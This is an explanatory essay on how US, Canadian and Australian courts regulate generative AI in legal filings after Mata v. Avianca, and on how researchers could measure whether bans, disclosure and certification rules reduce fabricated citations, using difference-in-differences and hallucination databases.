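# What differing court and agency rules on AI use can teach, and how such rules spread

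## Rules on AI use, and what a natural experiment is

In 2023 courts and government agencies began to adopt rules on artificial intelligence for the people who work for them or appear before them. An AI-use rule is any order, rule, practice note or policy on whether and how people may use AI in such work. (A practice note is a court's published instructions to those who appear before it, a form common in Australia.) Most of the rules for courtrooms concern generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that write text on request. Some judges forbid these tools, some ask filers to disclose their use or sign a certificate, and some only point to the duties that lawyers already had. Rules differ across the courts and agencies of the United States, Canada and Australia, often between bodies that do much the same work, which gives researchers a chance to compare what followed from each choice.

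### Mata v. Avianca and the duties already in force

The court rules began with Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a metal serving cart on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in New York to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filing, had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases. Lawyers now use the term "fabricated citation" for a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist.

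Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, searched and could not find them either, so he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. They filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also invented. Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes one in which a wrongful-death claim by Susan Varghese turns without explanation into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge whose name ChatGPT had put on an invented opinion, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

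Castel saw nothing improper in a lawyer's use of a reliable AI tool. He faulted the neglect of an old duty, since "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys". The main such rule in federal civil cases is Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, a lawyer must sign every pleading, motion and other paper, and a person without a lawyer must sign their own. By signing, the person certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the paper serves no improper purpose, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to. A judge may punish a breach, but only as much as needed to deter a repeat.

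Lawyers also owe duties to their profession. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, applied its model rules of conduct to AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), the opinion advises that lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of a tool's capabilities and limitations, and that how much they check its output should depend on the tool and the task. They may check less if their earlier tests of the tool give good grounds for relying on it. Williams objects that nobody can judge how much checking a tool needs without knowing how often it fails, how serious the failures are and how easy they are to notice, and that adequate figures on these do not exist for legal work.

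Scholars disagree on whether these duties were enough. In *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) argued that Rule 11 already covers invented cases, so new orders mostly duplicate it and leave litigants to work out what each judge requires. In *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, Gunder (2024) replied that amendments in 1993 had narrowed the rule so much that courts will generally be unable to use it against a lawyer who was merely careless. Gunder thinks this gap probably explains why judges started writing their own orders.

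*Mata* fits either reading. Castel punished the lawyers under the old rule, but he based the penalty on bad faith and said the record would look quite different if they had owned up early. The case also casts doubt on the value of signatures, because LoDuca had already declared under penalty of perjury that the contents of his filing were true. A certificate that specifically mentioned citations might have led him to ask Schwartz about them, or he might have signed that as well.

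### From bans to reminders

Judge Brantley Starr of Texas issued the first order on AI three days after *The New York Times* reported the affair. It was a standing order, which applies to every case before the judge who issues it. Many others followed, ranging from outright bans to reminders.

The strictest rules ban AI use. Newman (2023), a federal judge in Dayton, Ohio, wrote in *Standing Order Governing Civil Cases*, as amended in August 2025, that no lawyer or self-represented ("pro se") litigant "may use Artificial Intelligence" in preparing a filing. The order exempts legal databases, internet search engines and ordinary office software such as Word. Greenberg's *Order on the Use of Generative AI and Shadow Counsel* also exempts legal databases, but it bans the AI summaries that Google and Bing show with their results. Whole courts can adopt bans too, as Lakewood Municipal Court did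 in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

Under a disclosure rule, people may use AI but must say so. In June 2023, the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba wrote that "the materials must indicate how artificial intelligence was used". Other judges want the name of the tool, or the passages it helped to write.

A certification rule requires a signed statement, usually that a person has checked the citations. One standing order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia has filers certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have "independently reviewed this document to confirm accuracy" and that the law it relies on is sound and fits the case. Judges often require both disclosure and certification. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* quotes an order by Leslie Kobayashi, a federal judge in Hawaii, that requires filers to name the tool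 and certify that they checked what it wrote. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that from the start of 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver may strike a filing or dismiss an appeal when a filer breaks its new certification rule.

Some courts require filers to check AI output but not to state that they have done so. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a filer to make sure that any AI-written portion "has been verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". Connecticut's state judges adopted a similar duty in 2026, with penalties that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

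The mildest rules remind filers of duties they already have. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago, for example, wrote that Rule 11 "continues to apply", in an order that also requires disclosure of AI use. A court may go further and expressly permit AI use. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy does so, with safeguards, according to the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).

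Rules with the same label can be hard to compare because courts do not agree on what counts as AI, so two "disclosure rules" can require quite different things. The Oklahoma rule covers systems that generate content in response to a prompt. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) covers "any technology that simulates human intelligence". The UNC Law Library points out that the databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order their search results for decades, so a lawyer under a broadly worded disclosure rule may use AI without knowing it. Grossman and colleagues ask whether correcting one's prose with Grammarly counts.

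### What a rule is for

Judges have given several reasons for their orders. Newman wants to stop people "citing false, misleading and/or hallucinated cases and law". Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade, which handles companies' trade secrets, was worried about confidentiality, so filers there must certify that their use of AI has not passed business secrets to anyone unauthorized to see them. *Standing Order on the Use of Generative Artifical Intelligence* (Graham, 2025) mentions both accuracy and the volume of filings. Judges also have an interest in spending less time on checking. Castel listed the court's lost hours among the harms of fake opinions, along with the opponent's wasted money and the client's loss of any real argument.

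Another aim is access to the courts for people without lawyers, which conflicts with the other aims. For many of these people a chatbot is the only help available, so a ban affects them first. Williams cites a finding that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimated that, after AI tools became public, a net 13.9% of the complaints that self-represented litigants wrote without a court form showed signs of AI drafting.

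They also have a duty to check, though it is less clear how much of a burden this is. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found that litigants are at a disadvantage without a subscription to a commercial legal database. Some checking is free, however. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites that display a reported decision when someone types in its citation, and he had looked for the Varghese case and failed to find it. It is harder to check for free what an unreported decision says or whether a later court has overruled a case.

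A ban might reduce fabricated citations but also turn away people who cannot write a readable complaint on their own. A disclosure rule might leave the number of fabricated citations unchanged but still save a judge time by marking the papers that need a closer look. It might instead add work if the judge reads the disclosures and still checks every citation. Saying that a rule "works" is meaningful only once someone has chosen its aim, which determines what to count.

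### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

Courts do not assign rules at random, so researchers have to rely on the differences that judges and officials happen to create. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural experiment as events or processes "outside the control of a researcher" that divide a population into groups with different exposure to something. One of its public health examples is alcohol pricing. In 2018 Scotland set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol and England did not, so researchers compared the trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries. England was the comparison group, a similar population without the change, and its trends were used to estimate what would have happened in Scotland without the minimum price.

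De Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health*, found the literature ambiguous about what counts as a natural experiment. Some writers reserve the term for cases where the sorting into groups was as good as random. Only the broad definition is of much use for studying AI-use rules, because judges mostly choose their rules deliberately. The strict definition still helps in judging the quality of a comparison, which deserves more trust the closer the sorting came to chance.

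A comparison group is needed because the number of fabricated citations can change for reasons other than a court's rule. Henderson reported that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of court cases involving fabricated citations, found that such cases declined in 2026 and credits greater awareness and better AI models. A court that adopted a rule in January 2026 and counted again in December would quite likely have seen a fall with or without the rule.

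Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the trend. One takes the change in the group that got the rule, and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that did not:

effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without the rule)

The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Fabricated citations per 10,000 filings | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
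| Court with a rule | 12 | 8 | −4 |
| Court without a rule | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −2 |

The rate fell by 4 at the court with the rule and by 2 at the court without one, so the rule's estimated effect is −2. Someone who looked only at the first court would credit the rule with the whole fall of 4.

That answer assumes parallel trends, which *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) defines as the average gap between the two groups staying constant without the treatment. In the illustration, the gap beforehand was 1 (12 against 11). Had it stayed at 1, the court with the rule would have ended at 10, but it ended at 8. Nobody can observe that 10. Researchers can check whether the two courts moved together in earlier years and choose a comparison court that resembles the adopting one. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of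 AI coding tools, recommends both steps, though neither proves the assumption.

Two more invented examples show how much the estimate depends on this assumption. Suppose that a year earlier both courts had stood at 10, so that the gap had been growing by 1 a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, the court with the rule would have ended at 11 without it, and the estimated effect becomes −3. Or suppose that two courts start at different levels, and one falls from 30 to 24 under a rule while the other falls from 10 to 8 without one. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of −4, but both courts improved by a fifth, so in proportional terms the rule had no effect.

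Chance is a problem too, because fabricated citations are rare. Suppose each figure in the table comes from 10,000 filings. Counts of rare, independent events vary by roughly their square root, so the estimate of −2 has a standard error of about 6.3 (the square root of 12 + 8 + 11 + 9) and can't be distinguished from no effect. A researcher would need about 400,000 filings per court in each period to reduce the standard error to 1 and begin to detect an effect of 2. The error in real data is probably larger, since fabricated citations come in clumps. The *Mata* lawyers, for example, submitted at least six invented opinions in a single case.

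### What can go wrong

Even with plenty of filings, several things about the way courts adopt rules can spoil the comparison.

Courts tend to act after a scandal. In the thirty days after the press reported *Mata*, at least four American judges and two Canadian courts issued orders on AI. When a court acts after a bad year of its own, the next year will probably be better whatever the court does. If the court in the illustration normally has a rate of 10, and bad luck had raised it to 12, its return to normal accounts for the whole estimated effect. News of a scandal can also change behaviour directly. Craig and colleagues cite research in Barbados on whether the public debate over a tax on sugary drinks, rather than the tax itself, had put people off buying them.

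An AI rule may take effect at the same time as other changes. Greenberg's one-page order bans generative AI and also bans lawyers from secretly ghostwriting for a party. If filings then improve, nobody can tell which ban caused the improvement. Outside the courtroom, AI models improve, research tools add citation checkers, and law firms train their staff. Those changes cancel out only if they affect both groups equally.

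Rules also affect people outside the court that adopted them. A lawyer who practises before six judges may well use one checking routine for all of them, designed to suit the strictest. The comparison court then improves because of a rule it never adopted, and the rule looks weaker than it is. If half of the 2-point fall in the illustration's comparison court came from this, the true effect is −3. A rule can also look stronger than it is, if people take the behaviour elsewhere. Craig and colleagues mention smoke-free school policies that displaced pupils' smoking to other places.

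The compliance rate is the share of people bound by a rule who do what it requires. It is hard to measure for a disclosure rule, because people who use AI without disclosing it look the same as people who never used it. A low rate changes what a result can mean. Suppose a tenth of filers obeyed the rule in the illustration, and the rule works only through those who obey. Their filings must then have improved by 20 fabricated citations per 10,000 to lower the court's average by 2. That is twice the rate the whole court would have had without the rule. It could happen only if those who obeyed had been the worst offenders, which seems unlikely, so a careful reader would suspect another cause. If the estimate were zero, the rule might still be a good one that hardly anybody follows.

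Finally, *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that the standard calculation can go wrong when courts adopt rules at different dates. The error comes from comparing courts that adopt later with courts that already have a rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rule lowers the rate of fabricated citations by 1 per 10,000 filings in its first year and by a total of 3 from its second, as lawyers get used to it. One court adopts the rule in 2024 and another in 2025. Between those years, the rate falls by 1 in the later court and by a further 2 in the earlier one. Subtracting the earlier court's change from the later court's makes the later court's rule appear to have added one fabricated citation per 10,000 filings, although the rule lowered the rate in both courts.

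Athey and Imbens (2018) showed in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that if adoption dates are random, the standard method still gives an unbiased estimate of a certain weighted average of the effects. But courts that adopt a rule after a scandal have not picked their dates at random. It is safer to compare each adopter only with courts that have no rule yet, though each new adoption leaves fewer of them.

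## Counting fabricated citations and AI-written filings

To compare courts, researchers need to know how many fabricated citations each one receives. No court has that figure, because getting it would require looking up every citation in every filing. Researchers instead count the decisions in which judges mention fabricated citations, run filings through software that estimates whether AI wrote them, or test how often AI models invent cases.

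### What the Charlotin database counts

The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began in April 2025. It lists decisions that discuss the use of AI in "more than a passing reference" and find or imply that a party relied on invented material. An opposing party's accusation alone isn't enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions.

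A fabricated citation reaches the list only if someone notices it, the judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and covers the United States best because its court records are easier to get. Small technical changes can also affect what searches find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how an alert for cases with fabricated citations broke when Westlaw and Lexis reworded their warnings about invented authorities.

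The entries vary, and many record only a warning. In one from January 2026, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court had not established whether the brief contained any fabrications, but Charlotin ran it through his own citation checker and found at least two. The list itself seems to contain few mistakes. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, checked 117 entries for American lawyers and found two miscoded cases and one duplicate.

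Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of the American entries (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Robert reported that the worldwide total was 2,334 by November 23.

These numbers are small compared with the volume of litigation. Americans file about 150,000 federal civil cases a year, not counting prisoners' petitions, and state and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation. Charlotin told Robert that there are not that many cases, "all things considered". But nobody knows how many fabricated citations go unnoticed, or how many filings were written with AI's help, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

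### Whether cases fell in 2026

In April 2026 Charlotin said the rate was still rising, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Robert's figures as of November show a decline, from 5.1 cases a day in the first quarter to 4.1 in the third. The quarterly totals are 462, 435 and 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

Recent quarters always look low in a list like this, because decisions take time to reach it. An older count gives an estimate of the shortfall. The database held 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert's quarterly figures add up to 1,390 for 2026, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 for earlier years. So the database gained about 230 pre-2026 decisions after the December count, an increase of about a third.

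The third-quarter figure would need to grow by 23% to match the first quarter's, and by more if the first quarter's also grows. That could happen, but it is less likely than the December comparison suggests, because Charlotin had already had almost eight weeks to find missed third-quarter cases. The fourth-quarter figure is too recent to mean much.

Another way to test the report is to measure how fast the list itself grew, counting each decision on the day it was added rather than the day it was issued. Besides the totals already given, Willison (2025) gives one for May 25, 2025, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives one for June 4, 2026. Vaquill's count reflects the database's last update, on October 10.

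| Period | Total at start and end | New entries per day |
|---|---|---|
| May 25 to December 29, 2025 | 116 to 712 | 2.7 |
| December 29, 2025 to June 4, 2026 | 712 to 1,545 | 5.3 |
| June 4 to October 10, 2026 | 1,545 to 2,184 | 5.0 |
| October 10 to November 23, 2026 | 2,184 to 2,334 | 3.4 |

On this measure there was hardly any slowdown until October, and then a drop of about a third. At least 33 of the 150 entries in the last period were stragglers from before October, so new decisions were arriving more slowly still. (Robert's figures imply 2,217 decisions from before October, 33 more than the whole database held on October 10.)

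This measure depends on how fast Charlotin works, and freeCodeCamp reported in June 2026 that the maintainers could not keep up. If they cleared a backlog over the summer, the summer rate is too high and the real autumn drop was smaller than it appears. The last rate also depends on when Robert read the total. If the total of 2,334 was already a week old when the article appeared, the rate was 4.1 a day.

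A separate British list shows no fall. It had 76 confirmed or suspected cases on September 3 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). But the list is much smaller, and additions to it may also be old cases.

Cases probably fell late in 2026, but it is too early to say by how much. Any decline also started from a high level, since Vaquill counted 361 entries for American lawyers in 2026 by October 12, compared with 207 in all of 2025.

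A fall in the count may also mean that the errors have become harder to notice. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in New Orleans observed that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law" (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). An invented quotation is harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read the decision rather than just search for the case. If AI models now invent fewer cases but just as many quotations, judges will catch fewer errors, and the count will fall by more than the filings have improved.

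### How a rule can raise the count

A court's rule can affect how hard judges look for fabricated citations as well as what people file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court receives 100 filings a year with fabricated citations, and that its judges notice 20 of them and write about those. The court then adopts a certification rule. Filers take more care, and bad filings fall to 70. But the judges now have a rule to enforce, so they start looking up citations and catch half of the 70. The database gains 35 entries from this court instead of 20, a 75% increase, even though the number of bad filings has fallen by 30%.

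The error can also go the other way. If judges trust the signed certificates and check less, they might catch only 10 of an unchanged 100, and the rule will seem to have halved the problem. The Tenth Circuit's new certification rule could therefore raise or lower the court's count.

Difference-in-differences doesn't solve this problem, because checking changes only at the court with the rule. A better method is to draw random samples of filings from both courts, before and after the rule took effect, and check every citation the same way. A database search is enough to detect invented cases.

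Subtler errors have to be found by reading, and AI can do only part of that work so far. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and had the model GPT-5 look for them using legal databases and the web. It caught every non-existent case and 84.0% of the passages that misrepresented a real one, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

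False alarms are a bigger obstacle for an audit. In their paper, Liu and colleagues report a recall of 84.4%, which is the share of real errors that GPT-5 caught, and an F1 score of 55.0%. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that were correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The implied precision is about 41%, so a person would have to dismiss about six false alarms for every four real errors. The proportion of false alarms would be higher in ordinary filings, where errors are presumably rarer than in a test set with planted ones.

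### Detecting AI-written complaints

A court that bans AI or requires disclosure also needs to know how many of its filings AI wrote. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, estimated this for American federal courts with Pangram, a commercial detector that had produced very few false alarms in an earlier comparison of four tools. For each year from 2019 to 2026, they picked a random day, then a random civil case from that day, and repeated this until they had 200 usable complaints. They left out prisoners' cases and files with almost no text, and removed the header that the courts' electronic filing system adds. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it.

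Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, or 0.1%. It flagged 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026. Because there are only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 24%.

The complaints came from RECAP, a free archive that grows when users of a browser extension open court documents. Those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive has too few cases by self-represented litigants. Shah and Levy reason that if such litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher than 18%. The only opposite bias they could think of was that chatbots might encourage people to upload their complaints, and they found no sign of this in informal tests. Another possibility is that journalists and researchers interested in AI open, and thereby upload, the cases in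 which they suspect its use. That could inflate the recent figures, though probably not by enough to explain a rise from almost nothing.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises both the detector and the argument that AI explains the rise in people going to court without lawyers. Shah and Levy had found that such people brought or defended 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, up from a long-term average of 11%, and thought this hard to explain without AI. Georgetown Law points to rising household debt and to federal agencies' retreat from enforcement in 2025, which left people to sue for themselves. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI alone caused the rise, but Shah and Levy had not claimed to prove a cause. They note that there is no comparison group because everyone got the new models at once.

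Critics object that the detector's code is secret and that the comparison Shah and Levy cite did not test it on legal writing. Georgetown Law adds that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers, and that in one study paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) lists similar weaknesses.

Shah and Levy ran Pangram on legal writing from before ChatGPT. It flagged one in 800 of those complaints, so false alarms can't plausibly account for 18%. This is weaker evidence about self-represented litigants who write in a second language, since the archive probably contains few of them. If paraphrasing led Pangram to miss AI text, the true share would be higher.

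Work on state courts gives more reason for caution. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reported that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers therefore built a test set, PhantomDocket, from a set of controls and filings in Charlotin's database whose invented cases reveal AI use. They then estimated what share of new complaints resembled those filings more than complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara, the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt-collection suits.

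This method also has a bias, because its examples come from people whom judges caught. It would tend to miss filings by lawyers who rewrite AI drafts and check the citations, since those filings may look quite different.

*The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson, scores 12,842 complaints by self-represented litigants on three features of their wording instead of using a commercial detector. It sets a threshold using complaints from before ChatGPT. The net figure of 13.9% is the share of complaints above the threshold after ChatGPT's release minus the share above it before. For example, if 5% of complaints passed the threshold before and 15% after, the net share would be 10%. The subtraction removes false alarms as long as people's own writing has not changed in the meantime.

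Self-represented litigants ought to have the higher share, but their 13.9% is below Shah and Levy's 18%, mostly because the two figures cover different periods. The 13.9% in *The New Pro Se* is an average from ChatGPT's release to September 2025. Shah and Levy's figures for roughly the same years, 2023 to 2025, average 5.0% in a sample dominated by lawyers, so the estimate for people without lawyers is almost three times as high. The two methods differ too much for that ratio to be exact, but it fits the belief that these litigants use AI more.

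Neither study measures fabricated citations. A complaint can be entirely AI-written and still accurate, which a certification rule would allow. The share of filings flagged as AI-written is more useful for judging a ban or a disclosure rule. If, hypothetically, AI wrote 20% of a court's filings and 2% of filings came with a disclosure, about a tenth of the people who used AI complied. Under a ban, the flagged share is harder to interpret because people who want to hide their use of AI will reword its output. The share may then fall even if they use AI as much as before.

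### How often AI models invent citations

The errors also depend on the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same hundred or so legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 was a statistically significant step backwards, with an error rate of 6.57%.

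The error rate per citation understates the risk that a document contains an error. Documents in the test averaged about ten citations. If each citation independently has a 6.57% chance of being wrong, a document with ten has about an even chance of containing at least one error. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. A model could therefore become more accurate per citation and still put errors into more documents.

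Older figures are not directly comparable. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 gave invented answers to 58% of questions about federal court cases, and the open model Llama 2 to 88%. The models in that study answered questions about cases rather than writing drafts, so the difference between 58% and 6.57% does not measure progress.

Liu and colleagues' finding appears to contradict Charlotin's view that better models explain most of the fall in cases, but both could be right. GPT-5.1 is now out of date, and its successors may invent less. Lawyers with paid tools may also have seen improvements that users of free ones did not. The database can't settle the matter, because only 117 of the 587 entries Vaquill counted for American lawyers name the tool. Any effect of a new model would also appear late, because judges write their decisions some time after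 the filing arrives.

### Changes that no rule caused

New models reach every court at about the same time but do not affect every filer equally. If most filers at one court are large firms with paid research tools and most at another are people using free chatbots, an improvement in the free chatbots will reduce the number of fabricated citations at the second court and barely change it at the first. Comparing the two courts would then make a new rule look more effective than it was if the second court had just adopted it, and less effective if the first had.

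The rise in self-representation causes a similar problem. Suppose that 40 in every 10,000 filings by self-represented litigants contain a fabricated citation, against 5 in 10,000 by lawyers. These rates are invented, but the shares of self-represented filers used here are close to the real ones. If that share rises from 11% to 17%, the court's overall rate rises from 8.9 to 11.0 per 10,000, an increase of almost a quarter, although nobody has become more careless. That increase is slightly larger than the rule's effect in the first difference-in-differences illustration, so it could hide the effect of a rule that worked.

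Comparing two courts removes this only if the mix of filers changes in the same way in both, and judging by the national figures, it often won't. *The New Pro Se* reports that the self-represented share of plaintiffs rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases but hardly changed in intellectual property cases. Complaints with signs of AI drafting were concentrated in particular regions. They also contained more citations than other complaints, so they had more chances to include a false one.

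Researchers can deal with much of this by comparing lawyers with lawyers and self-represented litigants with self-represented litigants, in the same kinds of case and the same months. But each division leaves fewer cases to compare. The October count included 1,492 American decisions, many of them from state courts. Even if all of them had come from the 94 federal trial districts, the average would be about 16 per district since 2023.

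## US federal trial judges with different orders in the same courthouse

A federal trial court, known as a district court, may have two judges or more than twenty, and each can issue standing orders. So two people who file similar lawsuits in the same courthouse on the same day may face different rules on AI use. Judges in the same courthouse make a better comparison than distant courts because they deal with the same local lawyers and much the same mix of cases.

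### Certificates, disclosures, bans and silence

Judge Starr's order, the first on AI, requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to sign a certificate. In the original version, quoted in the law blog post *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* (The Volokh Conspiracy), lawyers attested either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked whatever it drafted. Starr later made this a promise about all future filings and extended it to self-represented litigants. Lawyers and litigants file the certificate once, with their notice of appearance, and Starr strikes the filings of anyone who leaves it out, according to Hunton's *Will Mandatory Generative AI Use Certifications Become The Norm In Legal Filings?* The current form, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, extends the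 checking to "quotations, citations, paraphrased assertions, and legal analysis".

Starr can see at once who has not signed the certificate. But signers don't have to say which half of the promise applies, so a signed certificate doesn't show whether AI wrote any of the filing.

A week after Starr's order, Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia took the opposite approach, requiring a statement only from filers who used AI "in any way." Under his *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they must plainly disclose that use and certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate. A filing without a statement may therefore come from someone who used no AI or from someone who ignored the order.

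Other judges in Baylson's district have different rules. Judge Kai Scott's *Standing Order Re: Artificial Intelligence* applies only when generative AI helped with a legal citation, and it calls for the name of the program. Judge Pratter's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* extended the disclosure duty to letters to the court. Judge Kelley Hodge only refers lawyers to the existing rules, according to the law firm Duane Morris. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to polish a brief's prose, but not its citations, must therefore disclose this to Baylson but not to Scott or Hodge.

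Newman's ban in Dayton requires anyone who discovers AI use in a document filed in the case, including the other side's, to inform the court immediately. He lists contempt and dismissal among the possible penalties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Judge Michael J. Newman (S.D. Ohio) on Use of AI* describes a milder response to a plaintiff who admitted using AI, which had produced fabricated citations. Newman dismissed the case on its merits and responded to the AI use by reminding both parties of the ban. Elsewhere in the district, Graham allows parties to use generative AI on certain terms.

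Even two bans in the Northern District of Ohio differ on search engines. Boyko's order exempts information from search engines such as Google and Bing, while Greenberg's treats their AI summaries as generative AI. A lawyer who uses a case found in Google's AI summary has broken Greenberg's order but arguably not Boyko's.

Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of Chicago also once prohibited any use of AI to draft memoranda, according to an April 2024 entry by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI. The current text of *Judge Coleman's Case Procedures* allows AI but requires people who use it to obey Rule 11 and its counterpart for the exchange of evidence, and forbids AI research that contains false propositions or cites non-existent cases. Fuentes, in the same district, has dropped the requirement to disclose AI use that once accompanied the reminder of Rule 11.

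The Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles, has a particularly wide range of orders on AI use. *Current AI Usage Rules in the Most Popular Patent Infringement Case Venues* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, quotes those in force in September 2026.

| Judge | Filer who used generative AI | Filer who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenfeld and six colleagues | Attaches a declaration that discloses the use and certifies the content | Does nothing |
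| Walter | Discloses the use and certifies citations, quotations, facts and analysis | Does nothing |
| Wright | Says so in certain briefs and certifies having checked them | Says so in the same briefs |
| Olguin | Signs as usual, which counts as certifying the AI content | Signs as usual |
| Park | Gets a reminder of Rule 11 | Gets the same reminder |

One of the six colleagues, Judge Kenly Kiya Kato, charges $500 for each violation. Walter strikes any document that lacks a required certification.

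Judges kept issuing new orders in 2026. The Western District of Texas had none until June 25, when Judge Ernest Gonzalez began to require lawyers who draft with generative AI to name the tool and certify that they verified the document and disclosed nothing confidential. In the Northern District of California, Judges Eumi Lee and Araceli Martínez-Olguín want a certification from the lead trial lawyer and a record of every prompt. Their colleague Rita Lin, in her standing order of May 2026, only reminds lawyers to confirm their research themselves. Sidley found no AI disclosure rule for the District of Delaware or any of its judges.

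Some judges require more than a signature on the certificate. Judge Cronan of New York requires a detailed description of the steps taken to verify the AI tool's output, according to Yeary of the Drug and Device Law blog. Someone who had checked nothing would have to invent those steps, which is harder than signing a standard sentence.

### One rule for a whole district

Some districts have adopted a single rule for all their judges, though differences between judges may remain. Hawaii's did so in November 2023 with a general order on "unverified sources", a term that covers AI output and briefs by paid writers who did not tailor them to the case. Anyone who relies on such a source must declare it and confirm that the material is not fictitious. No declaration is needed if all the sources are on Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service. But Judge Kobayashi, in *Disclosure and Certification Requirements*,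 asks filers to disclose any use of generative AI and name the tool.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska has required a certificate with every brief since December 2024. The filer certifies either that no generative AI helped to draft the document or that a person verified the accuracy of the AI-written text. The court's *2025 Proposed Local Rules Amendment* (2025) puts the certificate in the same rule as word limits, a similarly routine requirement. Ropes & Gray describes a self-represented plaintiff who used AI and left out the certificate. Judge Gerrard declined to strike the brief, because it contained no substantive misrepresentations of law, but warned that a repeat could bring sanctions.

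The Western District of North Carolina is stricter, requiring filers to certify that they used no AI for research, apart from AI built into traditional legal research tools, and that a lawyer or paralegal checked every statement and citation. Yeary classifies this as a ban, although it is written as a certification requirement.

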